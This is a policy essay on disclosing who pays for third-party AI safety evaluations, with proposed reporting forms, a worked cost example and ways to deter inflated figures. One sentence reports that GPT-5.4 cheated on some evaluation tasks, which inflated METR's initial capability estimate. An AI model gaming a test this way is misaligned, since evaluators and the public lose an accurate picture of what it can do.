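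SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It promises to disclose which was the case in every public report, but doesn't promise to publish the amount. This disclosure should settle whether SecureBio took money for testing GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's survey answer left open.

SecureBio says this is how it follows AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It developed the standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum and contributions from METR staff. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's launch, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce. These organisations do much of the work a ranking would need to count, so cost disclosure could spread quickly if their shared standard included an entry for it.

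OpenAI's playbook gives the most detail on quantities. For scientific reasons, it recommends that evaluators report the number of tokens and attempts, the time taken and the cost of running the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, so a score means little unless readers know the limit.

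The same token count would work for the credits entry, and evaluators who follow OpenAI's advice would already have it. But the "budget" in the playbook is what the model could use during the test, which may be a small part of what the evaluator spent. When METR tested GPT-5.4, for instance, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had cheated on some of them, and METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours. The reviewers' salaries wouldn't appear in the inference cost, and the playbook doesn't cover who pays for either.

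The Canadian government's guidance is weaker on spending. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) in a series by an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and their relationship with the developer. An evaluator could do this by writing "the developer paid us", which helps readers judge bias but doesn't show how much either side spent.

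The Frontier Model Forum wants "sustainable funding models" for evaluators and standard reporting that lets readers compare assessments from different providers. It doesn't propose that developers disclose what they pay evaluators. This may be because its report is mainly about how to carry out assessments, but its members are also the companies that would have to publish the figures.

These proposals mostly treat money as background that helps readers interpret a result. To compare developers, we also need to know how much each party contributed.

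### What evaluators should report

The evaluator should report the total cost and its funding sources, as under the OECD's rules for research spending. The developer should report what it contributed, including anything that does not pass through the evaluator's accounts.

An evaluator might spend $500,000 testing one model, with $200,000 coming from a fee the developer pays and $300,000 from a foundation. The evaluator also uses 8 billion free tokens, which the developer normally sells for $10 per million and which cost it $3 per million to serve. The developer's engineers spend 300 hours helping, at $150 an hour.

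| Contribution | Evaluator reports | Developer reports | Developer's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $200,000 received | $200,000 paid | $200,000 |
| Foundation grant | $300,000 received | Nothing | $0 |
| Free tokens | 8 billion used | $24,000 at marginal cost ($80,000 at list price) | $24,000 |
| Staff time | Which teams helped | 300 hours, costing $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Total | $500,000 spent | | $269,000 |

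The evaluation cost $569,000 in all, and the developer covered 47% of it. The fee appears in both reports, so anyone can check that the reports agree, but it is counted only once in the total.

The total cost of an evaluation should include more than the researchers' time. For example, it should include legal work such as Neal & Leroy's advice to METR on structuring the *Frontier Risk Report* project and negotiating the agreements with developers. If a law firm gives its time for free, the evaluator should list that time as an in-kind contribution from the firm. For a joint project, the evaluator should report shared costs only once.

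Small evaluators could reasonably object to the paperwork. A form that takes $3,000 of staff time would equal 0.6% of the cost of a $500,000 evaluation but 15% of the cost of a $20,000 one. *Audit Cards* acknowledges this problem for its own template. One expert interviewed for the paper also said that time and other resources are often hard to measure when the work is chaotic.

For evaluations that cost less than, say, $50,000, the evaluator could give a cost range and name the funders, without detailed amounts. Larger evaluators could take most of the figures from payroll, invoices and token logs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting tool built to extract information from existing sources, partly because documentation that people must fill in by hand has never been widely adopted.

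Evaluators should keep these records themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Their agreement should therefore state from the start which figures the evaluator may publish, so that the evaluator doesn't have to ask permission after an unfavourable finding.

### What developers should report

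A developer should report its payments, the value of the credits and its staff's hours for each evaluation. It should also publish a yearly total for each of these, along with anything else it bought from the same evaluators.

Developers will probably object that fees are a commercial secret. A competitor could learn what an evaluator charges, or guess from a large payment that a new model is coming. Publishing the form only after the model's release would easily address the second worry. Much of what METR keeps secret about an unreleased model, such as which developer made it, is harmless once the model is on sale.

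Prices are a more lasting concern, but companies in other industries already disclose similar figures. Companies listed in the United States must publish what they pay their financial auditor each year, with separate figures for the audit, audit-related work, tax services and everything else. Anthropic, which has filed to go public, will have to do this if it lists. A similar "everything else" figure for AI evaluators would show whether a developer also buys software or consulting from the evaluator.

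If exact fees are still too sensitive, developers could publish ranges, but these may not be enough to rank them by spending. Suppose one developer makes four payments of between $100,000 and $500,000 each, while another makes a single payment of between $500,000 and $2 million. The first has spent between $400,000 and $2 million in total, so we can't tell which developer spent more.

A better solution is to give a cost range for each evaluation and an exact total for the year. With five evaluators, the total wouldn't reveal what any one of them charged. A developer with only one or two evaluators could give a range for the total too.

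Evaluators' totals can also reveal what a developer paid, even if the developer keeps that figure confidential. If an evaluator reports $900,000 in fees from three developers, and two disclose payments of $200,000 and $300,000, anyone can work out that the third paid $400,000. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The suggestion concerns dangerous technical information, but the same approach would suit fees. A trusted body could hold the exact figures, check that payments match receipts, and publish only the ranges and totals.

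A ranking that rewards spending also gives developers a reason to inflate their figures. A developer could send 20 engineers to a one-hour briefing and report 20 hours of support, or value its engineers' time at $400 an hour instead of $150, which would raise the cost of the 300 hours in our example from $45,000 to $120,000. The evaluator can't check the hours exactly, but it knows roughly who helped and could object to an absurd claim. Applying one hourly rate to every developer would remove the reward for choosing a high rate, though it would lose some accuracy because engineers cost some companies more.

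For credits, the evaluator's token count should take precedence over the developer's. An independent accountant could check privately what the tokens cost the developer, or the ranking could value every developer's tokens at the same fraction of list price, such as 30%. That fraction would be wrong for some companies, and a company that raised its prices would still gain, but much less than if the ranking used the full list price.

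Reuel and colleagues give some evidence that reports from two parties are better than a report from one. In their data on 5,816 AI models, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, those results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Test scores can differ for innocent reasons, such as a different setup, and so can cost figures, but nobody can notice a difference and look for the reason when only one party reports.

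Matching reports wouldn't catch a developer and an evaluator that agreed on a false number. The developer's financial auditor could compare the yearly total with the company's accounts, including any money the evaluator paid back. *Audit Cards* notes that other fields deal with dishonest disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A voluntary form would have neither at first, so a ranking should mark which figures someone independent has checked.

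A pooled fund would need its own report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. If the fund paid for an evaluation, the developer would enter $0 under cash paid, even if it had given the fund $5 million that year. The fund should therefore publish what each developer paid in and what each evaluator received. Anyone ranking developers would then add the $5 million to that developer's yearly total, regardless of whose models the fund tested.

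### What governments should report

For unclassified tests, a government institute can fill in the same form as any other evaluator. For classified tests, it could publish each year how many tests of each size it ran and what they cost in total. It should list grants to evaluators such as METR separately, because the evaluators would also report that money as funding.

Suppose an institute reports ten light tests at an average of $40,000 and eight full red-teaming exercises at an average of $700,000, for a total of $6 million. If it also confirms that a developer received one light test and two full exercises, we can estimate that taxpayers spent about $1.44 million testing that developer's models. The estimate could be well off if one exercise was unusually large, but it doesn't require the institute to disclose what it tested or found.

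A developer can report its own contribution to a test even if the test's contents are hidden from it. MINT Research reports that in a recent pilot at Google DeepMind, the company couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts, and that three of the company's researchers expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Google could presumably still measure how much computing power such a test used and how many hours its engineers spent setting it up.

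Sometimes even the number of tests for each developer may be too sensitive to publish, because it could suggest which models worry a government. The institute could then publish only the total for all developers. A ranking should mark the affected developers' figures for the evaluation they received as incomplete, because entering zero would treat secret tests as if they had never happened.
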